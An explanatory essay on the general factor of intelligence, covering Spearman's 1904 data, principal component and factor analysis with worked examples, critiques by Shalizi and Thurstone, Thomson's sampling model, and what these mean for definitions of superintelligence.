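# Is intelligence one quantity? The general factor, principal component analysis and superhuman intelligence

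## What is the general factor, and what would make intelligence one quantity?

The general factor of intelligence, or g, is a statistical summary of a pattern in mental test scores. People who do better than average on one kind of test tend to do better on the others too, even when the tests seem to have little in common. The English psychologist Charles Spearman described this pattern in 1904, and psychologists have argued ever since about what produces it. Some think g is a real property of the brain that a person has more or less of, while others think it is a convenient average. The argument also matters to people who write about artificial intelligence, because the phrase "more intelligent than any human" seems to imply that intelligence is one quantity that a machine could have more of.

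Much of the evidence in Spearman's *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904) came from a preparatory school for boys. Spearman collected the boys' examination rankings in Classics, French, mathematics and "English", which also covered history, geography and scripture. He also collected their rankings in music and tested how well each boy could tell apart two tones of nearly the same pitch. Older boys stood higher in the school, so he corrected the examination rankings by comparing each boy's place in the subject with his place by age. Then he measured how closely each list agreed with every other using the correlation coefficient, on which nearly every later claim about g depends.

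### Correlation and the positive manifold

Suppose that five pupils sit a vocabulary test and an arithmetic test.

| Pupil | Vocabulary mark | Arithmetic mark | Vocabulary, in standard deviations from the mean | Arithmetic, in standard deviations from the mean | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 7 | 18 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.75 |
| Ben | 9 | 14 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0.75 |
| Cora | 10 | 22 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
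| Dan | 11 | 20 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Eve | 13 | 26 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |

The mean vocabulary mark is 10. Ada scored 3 marks below it and Eve 3 above. The variance measures how widely the marks spread. It is the average of the pupils' squared distances from the mean, here (9 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 9) / 5 = 4. Its square root, the standard deviation, is 2 marks and serves as a typical distance from the mean. The arithmetic marks have a mean of 20, a variance of 16 and a standard deviation of 4. The fourth and fifth columns show each distance divided by its test's standard deviation, so that scores on the two tests can be compared.

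The correlation is the average of the products in the last column, 3.75 / 5 = 0.75. A product is positive when a pupil is on the same side of the mean in both tests and negative when the pupil is on opposite sides, so the average is high when the same pupils do well in both. It can run from −1 (perfect opposition) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to +1 (perfect agreement). Squaring it gives the share of the variance in one test that can be predicted from the other, here about 56 per cent. If every pupil gained ten marks in arithmetic, the correlation would stay at 0.75, because it measures how people differ from one another, not how good they all are.

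Spearman applied the same formula to ranks. For the 22 boys who took music lessons, he found these correlations:

| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

Every correlation in the table is positive. The one between Classics and French is unsurprising, but it is much harder to see why boys who do well in Classics should also tend to have a good ear for pitch, or why their standing in music should correlate more strongly with Classics (0.63) than with their ear for pitch (0.40). These are only tendencies, and the best musician in the school was far from ranking high in his other work.

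Spearman concluded that all branches of intellectual activity share "one fundamental function (or group of functions)", and that each also depends on something specific to it. After correcting for errors of measurement, he estimated the strength of the link between the shared function and each activity at 0.99 for Classics, 0.86 for mathematics and 0.70 for music. Psychologists now call such a number a loading. The exact values deserve little weight, because the sample was only 22 boys and the corrections did much to raise the figure for Classics to 0.99.

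When the same people take a battery, or set, of different mental tests, their scores on all the tests correlate positively with one another. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) describes it as robust across batteries, populations and cultures. The general factor of a battery is the single dimension that best accounts for these correlations. Researchers often estimate it with principal component analysis, which replaces many correlated scores with weighted sums of them. According to Krakauer, the sum that captures the most variance in human data typically captures 40 to 60 per cent of the total.

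Much of the rest also has a structure. Tests that use the same material, such as words or numbers, or the same operation, such as memorising, correlate more closely with one another than with other tests, as *Individual differences in the learning potential of human beings* describes. In 1993 the American psychologist John Carroll published a synthesis of hundreds of data sets that arranged these clusters in three layers, with g at the top. *Giftedness*, a review of theories of high ability, counts more than 70 narrow abilities in his bottom layer and eight broad ones in the middle, among them fluid intelligence (solving unfamiliar problems) and crystallized intelligence (using acquired knowledge). Raymond Cattell and John Horn had proposed a similar hierarchy with no top layer, because they rejected a single overarching factor. In 1997 Kevin McGrew merged the two schemes into the Cattell–Horn–Carroll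 model, now the most widely used classification of human abilities. A later version has 16 broad abilities, which suggests that the number depends partly on how finely researchers divide them.

### How an IQ score differs from g

IQ and g are different things, though people often use the terms as if they meant the same. An IQ, or intelligence quotient, is a measure of how one person ranks against others of the same age. The publisher of a test first gives it to a reference group, a large sample of people who resemble the general population. When someone takes the test later, the publisher finds where their total falls among the totals of people their age in that group, and converts that position into a number on a bell-shaped curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A person who scores higher than half of their age group in the sample gets 100. Scoring higher than about 84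 per cent gives 115, which is one standard deviation above the mean, and scoring higher than about 98 per cent gives 130. The word "quotient" comes from an older method, in which testers divided a child's mental age by the child's real age and multiplied by 100, so an eight-year-old who performed like a typical ten-year-old scored 125.

g belongs to a battery and a group of people. Someone who took the tests alone on a desert island would have marks but no standing on g, because the correlations that define it exist only across many people. Given the loadings, researchers can estimate where each person in a group stands, by giving more weight to the tests that reflect g more strongly. An IQ is closer to a plain total, so it also takes in whatever special skill each part of the test happens to require. In practice the difference is slight. On the widely used tests that David Wechsler devised,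 IQ and estimated g correlate above 0.95.

Neither number measures an amount of intelligence the way kilograms measure an amount of mass, so an IQ of 150 does not mean one and a half times the intelligence of an IQ of 100. The scale also has an upper limit. If a publisher could rank all eight billion or so people now alive, the first would be about 6.3 standard deviations above the mean, with an IQ of about 195. A machine that narrowly outscored everybody and a machine that left everybody far behind would both take the next place up. The ranking would not show the difference between them, and there is no procedure for assigning either one an IQ of 1,000.

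### Three claims about one number

People who call intelligence one quantity may have any of three claims in mind, and they easily slide from one to another.

- The summary claim: one number can stand in for a person's scores on a whole battery of tests without much loss.
- The common-cause claim: one real property of a mind raises or lowers its performance on all the tests.
- The universal-scale claim: one scale puts all possible minds in order, whether human, animal or artificial, and the order does not hang on somebody's choice of tests.

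The summary claim holds up fairly well for humans, though the number captures only half the variance. That claim describes the data, while the common-cause claim is about what produces them. Krakauer makes this distinction between "psychometric g", a statistical regularity, and "psychological g", a causal entity that would explain the regularity. Several theories of intelligence accept the regularity in some form but deny the entity. Spearman's 1904 wording left room for both views, since a "group of functions" might have many members.

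In *The Fundamental Intuition* (Cato Unbound, 2007), the psychologist Eric Turkheimer describes two abilities, h and i, that are unrelated, so knowing a person's h gives no clue to their i. Every mental test requires some mixture of the two. All the tests then correlate positively, because people with more h or more i have an advantage on every one. We can extend Turkheimer's example by supposing that every test requires h and i in equal parts. The sum h + i then predicts performance on each test as well as anything could, and one number summarises the battery almost perfectly. Yet two separate abilities still produce the scores. An injury that destroyed h would leave i untouched, and training might raise i without changing h.

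A common cause could exist in people without providing a scale that applies to every kind of mind. Suppose, for illustration, that nerve cells pass on signals faster in some people than in others, and that faster signalling improves every kind of thinking. That would fully explain the positive manifold in humans, but it wouldn't help us compare a six-year-old with AlphaZero, Google's program for chess, Go and shogi, because the program has no nerve cells. AlphaZero beats everyone at those three games, while the child can tell a story and guess why someone is upset. Which of them ranks higher depends on whether the observer cares more about board games or conversation. Anyone who wants to extend the human scale to other kinds of mind needs a further argument.

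### What superintelligence means

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the more familiar term, "superintelligence", as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills and wisdom among these fields, as well as creativity in science. His 2014 definition, which *AI as IA* (2025) quotes, covers any intellect whose cognitive performance is far above that of humans "in virtually all domains of interest". It does not specify what the intellect is made of or whether it is conscious. Both definitions require breadth, so Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, does not come close to qualifying. It greatly exceeded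 nearly all humans at chess but could do nothing else.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) defined "AI+" as a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, as one at least as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. He acknowledged that these definitions assume that intelligence exists and can be compared between systems. He adopted a single measure of intelligence as a simplifying assumption, to be revisited later in the paper. He also distinguished intelligence from speed, so a mind that ran faster, with no other relevant change, would not count as more intelligent.

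*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, gives a stricter definition of superintelligence. It reserves the term for a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks, such as tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. In 1998, Bostrom did not count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences, partly because they do some things worse than a single brain, such as holding a real-time conversation. Under the newer definition, a machine has to outperform groups of that size. Genewein and colleagues assume a continuum of intelligence based on average performance across all computable tasks, but they allow that a real system may be well above people at some tasks and not at others.

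The dispute over g bears on these definitions because they do not all need intelligence to be one quantity. Bostrom's wording of 2014 can apply to an ability profile, a list of a system's levels on many separate abilities, if the machine is far ahead of people on nearly all of them. Chalmers's comparison with the mouse needs a scale on which distances make sense. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) criticises Bostrom and the inventor Ray Kurzweil because they "seem to assume that intelligence is a one-dimensional property" without discussing intelligence at any length. The writer Kevin Kelly goes further and denies that "smarter than humans" means anything. Whether intelligence is one quantity also affects what we should expect from machines. If a single property drives all the abilities of a mind, and machines can have it too, then engineers who found a way to increase it would improve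 every ability together, and a machine that overtook mathematicians would probably soon overtake diplomats. If g merely summarises how human scores happen to vary, it gives no reason to expect this, and a machine could stay far ahead of people in one field and behind them in another for a long time.

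## What does principal component analysis show, and what can it not show?

Krakauer's figure of 40 to 60 per cent for human test scores comes from principal component analysis (PCA). Such a figure doesn't show that one thing lies behind all the scores, though people often cite it as evidence of that. An example with three tests shows why, and how PCA produces the figure.

### Finding the first component

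Suppose that a large group of pupils takes tests of vocabulary, reading and arithmetic, and that the scores have these correlations:

| | Vocabulary | Reading | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Reading | 0.7 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Arithmetic | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |

We express each mark in standard deviations from the test's mean, so each test has a variance of 1 and the three together have a total variance of 3. The first component is the weighted sum of the three scores that has the largest variance across pupils. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise we could make the variance as large as we liked by increasing the weights.

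If the weights are a, b and c, the variance of the sum is

a² + b² + c² + 2(0.7ab + 0.3ac + 0.3bc).

The squares always add up to 1, so the method has to make the bracket as large as possible. Large weights on vocabulary and reading add the most to it, because those two tests correlate most strongly.

The best weights form an eigenvector of the table, which means that multiplying the table by them scales every weight by the same factor. Here the weights are in the ratio 3 : 3 : 2. The vocabulary row gives (1 × 3) + (0.7 × 3) + (0.3 × 2) = 5.7, the reading row also gives 5.7, and the arithmetic row gives (0.3 × 3) + (0.3 × 3) + (1 × 2) = 3.8. Each result is 1.9 times the original weight. This factor is the eigenvalue, and it equals the variance of the weighted sum. A table for K tests has K eigenvectors, whose eigenvalues add up to K. The first component has the largest eigenvalue, and its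 share of the variance is that eigenvalue divided by K.

| Component | Vocabulary | Reading | Arithmetic | Eigenvalue | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1.9 | 63% |
| Second | 1 | 1 | −3 | 0.8 | 27% |
| Third | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.3 | 10% |

The first component is close to a pupil's total mark, with arithmetic counting for a little less. The second separates pupils who are better with words from those who are better with numbers, and the third separates good readers from pupils with large vocabularies. Together the three contain the same information as the original marks. We lose information only when we drop some of the components, and the method shows how to lose the least. Tal Yarkoni's essay *what the general factor of intelligence is and isn't* compares this to compressing a folder of text files. Compression works because the texts contain repetition, but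 the size of the compressed file doesn't show what the texts are about.

If we plot each pupil as a point, with one axis for each test, the first component is the direction in which the cloud of points is longest. The blogger dynomight (2021) drew such a cloud in *Factors of mental and physical abilities*, using the correlations among three tests that 12,813 members of the US armed forces had taken: paragraph comprehension, word knowledge and general science. Its three directions had relative lengths of 0.89, 0.36 and 0.28, so it was shaped roughly like a cigar.

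### Why the first component is so large

The share has a simple formula when every pair of tests has the same correlation, r. No test then differs from any other, so the weights are all equal. Each row of the table contains a single 1 and K − 1 copies of r, so the eigenvalue is 1 + (K − 1)r, and the first component's share is

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K.

If ten tests all correlate with one another at 0.3, the first principal component accounts for (1 + 2.7) / 10, or 37 per cent, of the total variance. With the same correlations, the share would be 44 per cent for five tests and about 31 per cent for a hundred. Ten completely unrelated tests would still give 10 per cent. Percentages from batteries of different lengths are therefore not directly comparable, and this also applies to AI benchmarks.

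Real correlations are unequal, but the formula still gives a minimum if we use the mean correlation for r. An equally weighted total captures exactly the share that the formula gives, and the first component captures at least as much because it has the best possible weights. In the example above, the mean correlation is 0.43, which gives a minimum of 62 per cent, and the first component captures only slightly more, 63 per cent. Someone who reports a large first component is therefore mostly reporting the mean correlation in another form.

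The first component's share of the variance can rise well above the minimum if a few tests are much more closely related than the rest. Suppose two tests in a battery of four correlate at 0.9 and every other correlation is zero. The mean correlation is only 0.15, which gives a minimum of 36 per cent, but the first component captures 47.5 per cent. It gives no weight to the other two tests. The percentage alone would not reveal this, so it helps to look at the weights too.

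In a battery where every correlation is positive, the weights will always be positive too. The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2007), in *g, a Statistical Myth*, points out that this follows from the Perron–Frobenius theorem. Under that theorem, a table of positive numbers has a single largest eigenvalue, and its eigenvector contains only positive numbers. The formula for the variance shows why. If vocabulary had a positive weight and arithmetic a negative one, their product would subtract from the total. Making both weights positive would increase the variance without changing the squares, so mixed signs can never give the maximum. Krijnen (2004), in *Positive Loadings and Factor Correlations from Positive Covariance Matrices*, proved similar results for factor analysis, including models with several layers of factors.

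A battery of positively correlated tests always has a first component on which all the tests count in the same direction. *A Rejoinder to Mackintosh* (Heene, 2008) calls this a tautology and objects to psychologists who offer it as evidence for g.

Shalizi uses data on cars to show how little knowledge of a subject the method requires. The first component of the ten recorded attributes rises with price, engine size, number of passengers, length, wheelbase, weight, width, horsepower and turning radius, and falls with fuel economy, so it roughly measures the car's size. The second component has sports cars at one end and minivans at the other, and the two components together capture 83 per cent of the variance. Size is a good summary of a car, but it is not one of the car's parts, and making a car longer would not give it more horsepower.

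Physical fitness shows a similar pattern. In three studies that dynomight examined, tests such as grip strength, pull-ups and sprinting had mostly positive correlations and no negative ones, so it is reasonable to call one person fitter than another. But Yarkoni argues that performance in sport depends on many things, including height, balance, reaction time and oxygen capacity. We don't infer from a first component of athletic scores that a single thing in the body produces athletic ability.

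### Spearman's test of a single factor

Factor analysis starts from a claim about where the scores come from, and the claim can turn out to be false. In Spearman's model, a person's standardised score on a test is

score = (loading × g) + specific part.

The specific parts are unrelated to g and to one another. To find the correlation between two tests, we multiply their scores together and take the average. Every product that involves a specific part averages out to zero, and g² averages 1. What remains is

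correlation between tests i and j = (loading of i) × (loading of j).

PCA makes no such prediction. When we apply it to tests of vocabulary, reading and arithmetic, the first component correlates with them at 0.88, 0.88 and 0.59. If these were Spearman's loadings, vocabulary and arithmetic would correlate at 0.88 × 0.59 = 0.52, but they actually correlate at 0.3. Factor analysis of the same tests gives loadings of 0.84, 0.84 and 0.36, which reproduce all three correlations. Arithmetic's loading is lower because factor analysis accounts only for what the tests share, while PCA tries to capture all of the variance, including what is specific to arithmetic. The single factor accounts for 51 per cent of the variance, compared with 63 per cent for the first component. With many tests, the two methods usually give similar results, and writers often treat them as the same method.

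Three correlations are just enough to work out three loadings, so a battery of three gives the model no real chance to fail. With four tests there are six correlations and only four loadings. Johnson (2014), in *Realism and Uncertainty of Unobservable Common Causes in Factor Analysis*, gives an example with loadings of 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The model then requires these correlations:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
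|---|---|---|---|
| Test 2 | 0.48 | | |
| Test 3 | 0.40 | 0.30 | |
| Test 4 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

There are three ways to split four tests into two pairs. For each split we multiply the two correlations:

- tests 1 and 2, tests 3 and 4: 0.48 × 0.20 = 0.096
- tests 1 and 3, tests 2 and 4: 0.40 × 0.24 = 0.096
- tests 1 and 4, tests 2 and 3: 0.32 × 0.30 = 0.096

The products must be equal because each is all four loadings multiplied together. The difference between any two products is called a tetrad difference, and under Spearman's model every tetrad difference is zero, apart from sampling error. If fast handwriting helps on both test 1 and test 2, and this raises their correlation from 0.48 to 0.60, the first product rises to 0.12 while the others stay at 0.096, so the model no longer fits.

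The scores of Spearman's schoolboys came fairly close to meeting the condition. For Classics, French, English and mathematics the three products are 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47, about as good a match as anyone could expect from 22 boys. Larger batteries did worse. Every added test creates new pairs that may share something besides g, and the number of conditions grows so quickly that a battery of 20 tests has nearly fifteen thousand tetrad differences. In *The Vectors of Mind*, the American psychologist Louis Thurstone (1934) reported that real data rarely satisfied the condition. Two tests might both require a large vocabulary, for example, or skill with geometrical figures. Researchers whose batteries passed had chosen tests with only one thing in common, or had removed the tests that spoiled the result. According to Heene, Spearman himself came to accept additional "group factors", which only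 some of the tests share.

Thurstone's reading of this seems fairer than Heene's view that it refutes Spearman's g. Failing the tetrad condition shows that one factor isn't enough, but leaves open whether one of several factors is general. The condition requires that two tests share nothing beyond the one factor, while a general factor requires only that all the tests share something. Many modern batteries also come close to passing. When dynomight removed the first component from the correlations among seven military tests, the remaining correlations were mostly small. Passing wouldn't prove that a general factor exists either, because Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that many independent abilities can produce the same pattern.

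### Other axes fit equally well

When researchers use two or more factors, the correlations between tests don't determine which factors to choose. *Multiple Factor Analysis* (Thurstone, 1931) explains this geometrically. It treats each test as an arrow from the centre of a sphere to its surface, with the correlation between two tests equal to the cosine of the angle between their arrows. Tests that correlate at 0.7 are about 46 degrees apart, and uncorrelated tests are at right angles. The factors are axes drawn through the sphere to describe where the arrows point. Researchers can turn the axes without moving the arrows, so the correlations stay the same.

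The following loadings, invented for illustration, give two descriptions of the same four tests.

| | General | Words versus numbers | Verbal | Numerical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.707 | 0.424 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Reading | 0.707 | 0.283 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Algebra | 0.707 | −0.283 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Arithmetic | 0.707 | −0.424 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

With two unrelated factors, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings on one factor plus the product of their loadings on the other. For vocabulary and arithmetic, the first description gives (0.707 × 0.707) − (0.424 × 0.424) = 0.32, and the second gives (0.8 × 0.2) + (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.32. The two descriptions also give the same correlation for every other pair of tests, but the first has a strong general factor while the second has only a verbal ability and a numerical one, with each test drawing on both.

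Thurstone found a real case of this in a battery of 20 tests that the psychologist William Brown had used to support Spearman. Two factors were enough to account for the correlations, and the tests fell into a verbal cluster and a perceptual one. Brown identified the perceptual cluster with g and attributed the rest to verbal ability. Thurstone thought it would be just as logical to call the verbal cluster general and treat perception as the special skill.

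PCA avoids this choice because only one direction has the most variance. But statisticians chose to pick that direction because it is useful for summarising data, and there is no reason why the causes of test scores should lie along it. When all the correlations are positive, the arrows representing the tests form roughly a cone, and a general factor runs up the middle. Thurstone was happy to use such an axis for rough practical descriptions, though he suspected that it was "fictitious" and that the real abilities lay near the edges of the cone.

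Rotating the axes doesn't change the angles between the tests or the clusters they form. Defenders of g reply that if we draw one axis through the verbal cluster and another through the numerical cluster, the axes will be less than 90 degrees apart, so the two abilities correlate and we need another factor above them to explain why. Shalizi answers that the mathematics doesn't identify what this higher factor is, and that it might be something quite different from a mental ability. For example, three separate skills could correlate because good nutrition and good schooling improve all of them, and the higher factor would then measure the quality of a child's upbringing.

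### One factor, several sets of scores

Even if Spearman's model fitted perfectly and everyone agreed on the loadings, nobody could work out exactly how much g each person had. Ten tests give ten scores per person, but the model has eleven unknowns per person, g and ten specific parts. A pupil who does well on every test may have a high g, or may have an ordinary g and happen to be good at each of the ten specific skills. The mathematician Edwin Wilson noticed this problem, known as factor indeterminacy, in 1928.

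Johnson explains how large it can be. Let R be the correlation between the factor and the best estimate of it that the test scores allow. The estimate accounts for a share R² of the factor's variance. The remaining 1 − R² is unrelated to any of the tests, so the data place hardly any restriction on it. Take one version of the factor that consists of the estimate plus some such remainder, and a second version that consists of the estimate minus the same remainder. Both fit the model perfectly. They agree on the first part and are exactly opposed on the second, so the correlation between them is

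R² − (1 − R²) = 2R² − 1.

Ten tests that all correlate with each other at 0.3 give an R of 0.9, and two equally valid sets of g scores can then have a correlation as low as 0.62. In Johnson's battery of four tests, R is 0.86 and the minimum correlation is 0.48. If R is below about 0.71, the two sets can even be negatively correlated, so that people who score high on one tend to score low on the other. Longer batteries raise the minimum, which reaches 0.89 with forty tests that correlate at 0.3.

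A first component doesn't have this difficulty, because anyone can calculate it as a weighted sum of the test scores. But it cannot do what Spearman wanted g to do. Johnson proves that no weighted sum of the test scores can be the common factor in a model like Spearman's, where the factor accounts for all the correlations and is unrelated to the specific parts. The component, which researchers can know exactly, and the factor, which is a candidate for the common cause, are therefore different quantities, even when both are called g.

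Indeterminacy does little to undermine the claim that the tests share a common cause. If a property of the brain affects performance on all the tests, each person has a definite amount of it, even if ten tests can't determine how much. Shalizi, a critic of g, gives the problem limited weight for this reason. It counts mainly against the claim that g is an exact and objective measure of intelligence.

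### A large factor from random numbers

The Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees a leading factor but does not determine its size. A defender of g might therefore concede that *some* general factor is inevitable, but argue that one as large as a third or a half of the variance must mean something. Shalizi tested this argument by having a computer randomly pick the ten correlations among five imaginary tests, each between 0 and 1, and reject any combination that no real data could have. For each remaining combination, he generated scores for 1,000 imaginary people and ran a factor analysis with one factor.

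The factor described 56 per cent of the variance in the first table and an average of 47 per cent over a thousand random tables. The share fell to 43 per cent with six tests, and to 29 per cent when Shalizi allowed only correlations between 0 and 0.5. He puts the typical figure for g on real intelligence tests at around a third.

The formula for the variance share makes these figures less surprising. The correlations in Shalizi's first table average 0.46, and any table with correlations that high will have a large leading factor. The experiment shows that a large factor is no sign of a single cause, since the computer generated the data without one. It doesn't show that random numbers look just like intelligence tests, because Spearman's one-factor model fit the first table badly. For instance, the model predicted a correlation of 0.52 between the first and fifth variables, and the actual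 one was 0.24. People who argue for g from the percentage of variance alone are relying on the size of the factor, which is less informative than how well a one-factor model fits.

### Did psychologists build the tests to correlate?

Shalizi programmed his computer to pick only positive correlations. The algebra produces a general factor once the correlations are positive, but it doesn't make them positive. If mental abilities were unrelated, we would expect the correlations between tests to scatter around zero. Ten tests have 45 correlations between them. If each correlation were independently as likely to be negative as positive, all 45 would be positive in about one in 35 trillion batteries. The correlations in real batteries are routinely all positive, and that needs an explanation.

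Shalizi attributes the positive manifold to how psychologists design the tests. They accept a new test if it correlates well with the old ones and drop it otherwise. He compares finding the positive manifold to listing large square numbers and then discovering that none of them is prime.

The history of testing gives this some support. Gibbons and Warne (2019), in *First publication of subtests in the Stanford-Binet 5…*, traced the origins of the tasks in four leading intelligence tests. Most of the formats date from 1908 or earlier, and psychologists have created only three since 1980. Today's tests are therefore closely related and should not each count as fresh evidence that abilities correlate. Wechsler, who published his first scale in 1939, took his tasks from earlier tests. According to Gibbons and Warne, he favoured tasks that correlated strongly with accepted measures of intelligence.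 He also wanted their results to be consistent, to distinguish between people at many levels of ability, and to agree with the opinions of people who knew the test-taker, such as a supervisor at work. Thurstone had noted in 1934 that test-makers chose tasks by how well they matched judgments of intelligence.

But Wechsler could choose tasks with high correlations only because such tasks already existed. Many of them came from Alfred Binet, who was trying to identify children who struggled at school. No one had picked the school examinations in Spearman's study for their correlations either. Thurstone doubted Spearman's method, but he thought it was quite difficult to find two tasks that both seem to require intelligence and that correlate negatively. Even Shalizi concedes in passing that almost any battery of mental tests will produce positive correlations.

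Better evidence comes from psychologists who did not want a general factor, or were not interested in one. *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, a long reply to Shalizi by a blogger who defends g, collects a number of cases:

- The designers of the 1989 Woodcock–Johnson battery regarded g as a statistical artefact and set out to measure nine broad abilities. All the correlations among its 29 tests are positive, though the lowest is only 0.05. Some of the tests came from an earlier edition.
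- The Cognitive Assessment System, or CAS, rests on a theory that replaces g with four separate mental processes. In 2001 Keith and colleagues analysed it together with a later Woodcock–Johnson battery and could not statistically distinguish the general factors of the two.
- Jean Piaget devised tasks to study the stages of development that all children go through, and had little interest in how children differ. In 1985 Humphreys and colleagues analysed 27 of his tasks, which 150 children had taken, and found a strong general factor. Their sample included an unusually large number of children with mild intellectual disabilities, which would have raised the correlations.
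- In a study of twins reared apart, the twins and many of their relatives took 42 tests from three different batteries. All 861 correlations were positive, including those between tests from different batteries.

The study of twins and the analysis of the CAS also address an objection from Heene, who points out that the first components of two batteries can have the same weights and still be completely uncorrelated. Almost identical weights therefore don't show that both batteries measure the same g, though psychologists sometimes draw that conclusion. To find out whether the components are correlated, researchers have to give both batteries to the same people.

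The best-known apparent exception is the work of the American psychologist J. P. Guilford, who proposed as many as 160 separate abilities. In 1964 he reported that up to a quarter of the correlations in his data were indistinguishable from zero. But most of the people he tested were university students, and selective admissions remove much of the variation in ability that correlations depend on. This effect can be large. When Shalizi kept only the imaginary test-takers who scored above 120 on the first variable, its correlation with the fifth fell from 0.24 to 0.02. When Alliger reanalysed Guilford's data in 1988, correcting for this and other distortions, all the correlations became positive.

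Shalizi is therefore right that a first component adds almost no information to the correlations it is computed from, and that test-makers' preferences have probably strengthened those correlations. His claim that those preferences created the correlations is much less convincing. The positive manifold also appears in school marks, in Piaget's tasks and in batteries whose designers hoped to avoid it, so it needs a psychological or biological explanation, which PCA cannot provide.

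## Can all mental tests correlate without a common cause?

Spearman explained the positive manifold by supposing that one property of the mind affects performance on every test. Psychologists have since proposed several other explanations for these correlations. The best developed are sampling theory, mutualism and process overlap theory, which all treat g as a statistic rather than a cause.

### Drawing on a pool of small elements

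In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson used dice to argue that tests can all correlate without a common cause. In a simple version, we roll a red die, a green die and a blue die many times, and after each roll we write down three totals: red plus green, green plus blue, and blue plus red. The dice don't influence one another, but any two totals share one die, which supplies half the variance of each, so they correlate at 0.5. Factor analysis of the totals gives a general factor on which each has a loading of 0.71, although no die contributes to all three. In Turkheimer's example, by contrast, every test required both h and i.

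Thomson went on to propose that the mind contains a very large number of small elements, which he called bonds, and that each test uses some of them. He did not commit himself to what the bonds were, except that some might be inherited and others might come from education. Suppose that there are N bonds, that people's levels on them vary independently with a variance of 1, and that test i uses each bond with probability pᵢ. A person's score is the sum of their levels on the bonds that the test uses. The expected correlation between two tests then follows in three steps:

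- Test i uses about pᵢN bonds. The variances of independent quantities add up, so the variance of its scores is pᵢN.
- Tests i and j have about pᵢpⱼN bonds in common. Only these contribute to the covariance, which is the average product of people's distances from the mean on the two tests, so the covariance is pᵢpⱼN.
- The correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations: pᵢpⱼN / √(pᵢN × pⱼN) = √(pᵢpⱼ).

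With 1,000 bonds and probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, the tests use about 500 and 400 bonds and share about 200. Their correlation is 200 / √(500 × 400), or 0.45. The number of shared bonds depends on chance, but it is typically only about 8 away from 200, which changes the correlation by less than 0.02. Thomson originally fixed how many bonds each test used instead of giving each bond a probability. Shalizi points out in *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) that the two versions are nearly equivalent when the pool is large.

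The formula has the same form as Spearman's, because √(pᵢpⱼ) equals √pᵢ × √pⱼ. Each test i therefore behaves as if it had a loading of √pᵢ on a single factor. For any four tests, the three products that Spearman compared all equal √(p₁p₂p₃p₄), so every expected tetrad difference is zero. A mind made of a thousand unrelated parts would therefore also produce the result that Spearman took as the mark of a general factor.

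In *g, a Statistical Myth*, Shalizi simulated a version of the model with 11 tests, the number in a widely used Wechsler battery. He created a pool of 500 abilities that different tests could share. For each test he picked between 1 and 500 of these at random and added between 1 and 500 abilities that no other test used. This made 2,766 abilities, all independent. He gave 1,000 imaginary people random levels of each ability, then calculated their test scores by adding up the relevant levels and a little random error. Although only three abilities contributed to all 11 tests, a single factor accounted for 48 per cent of the variance, with loadings from 0.42 to 0.96, and a standard statistical test found no evidence that a second factor was needed. In a thousand further runs, a single factor accounted for an average of 29 per cent of the variance, close to the third that Shalizi considers typical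 of real batteries.

### Is the pool just g in pieces?

In Thomson's model, the sum of a person's levels on all N bonds can serve as the general factor, g. A test that uses a proportion pᵢ of the bonds correlates with this total at √pᵢ, which is the test's loading. Once we control for the total, no correlation between the tests remains. What looks like a specific ability is only the effect of using some of the bonds and not others. Thomson counted this as an advantage over Spearman, who had to add specific factors and then suggest what they might be (quoted in Deary, Cox and Ritchie, 2016).

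Tredoux (2025) uses the same fact against Thomson in *A Gaggle of g's*, arguing that if any bond can contribute to any test, each bond is by definition a small piece of general ability. Thomson's theory would then be, in Tredoux's words, a "restatement of Spearman's ideas from a different starting point". In *G Factor Thoughts*, the blogger jordantgh makes the related point that height is the sum of the lengths of the legs, torso and head, but nobody thinks this makes height unreal.

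These critics are right that a total can be real and useful. But it is a summary, like the size of Shalizi's cars, and not a common cause. In Thomson's model, two people with the same total may have very different strengths.

The correlations between tests cannot settle which model is right. *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) updated Thomson's model and found that it was as viable as Spearman's and that no statistical method could tell the two apart. *Measuring mental capacity* (Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary, 2013) showed how to estimate a person's mental capacity under Thomson's assumptions from their test scores, and stressed that the two models imply radically different accounts of how the brain works.

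Thomson's version does have trouble with the details. Because of their clusters of similar tests, real batteries usually fail the one-factor test that Shalizi's artificial scores passed. This is fairly easy to repair by supposing that tests of the same kind draw on the same part of the pool. The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised harder problems:

- A test's loading should depend on how much of the pool it uses, so only broad and complicated tests should have high loadings. Some very narrow tests have them too.
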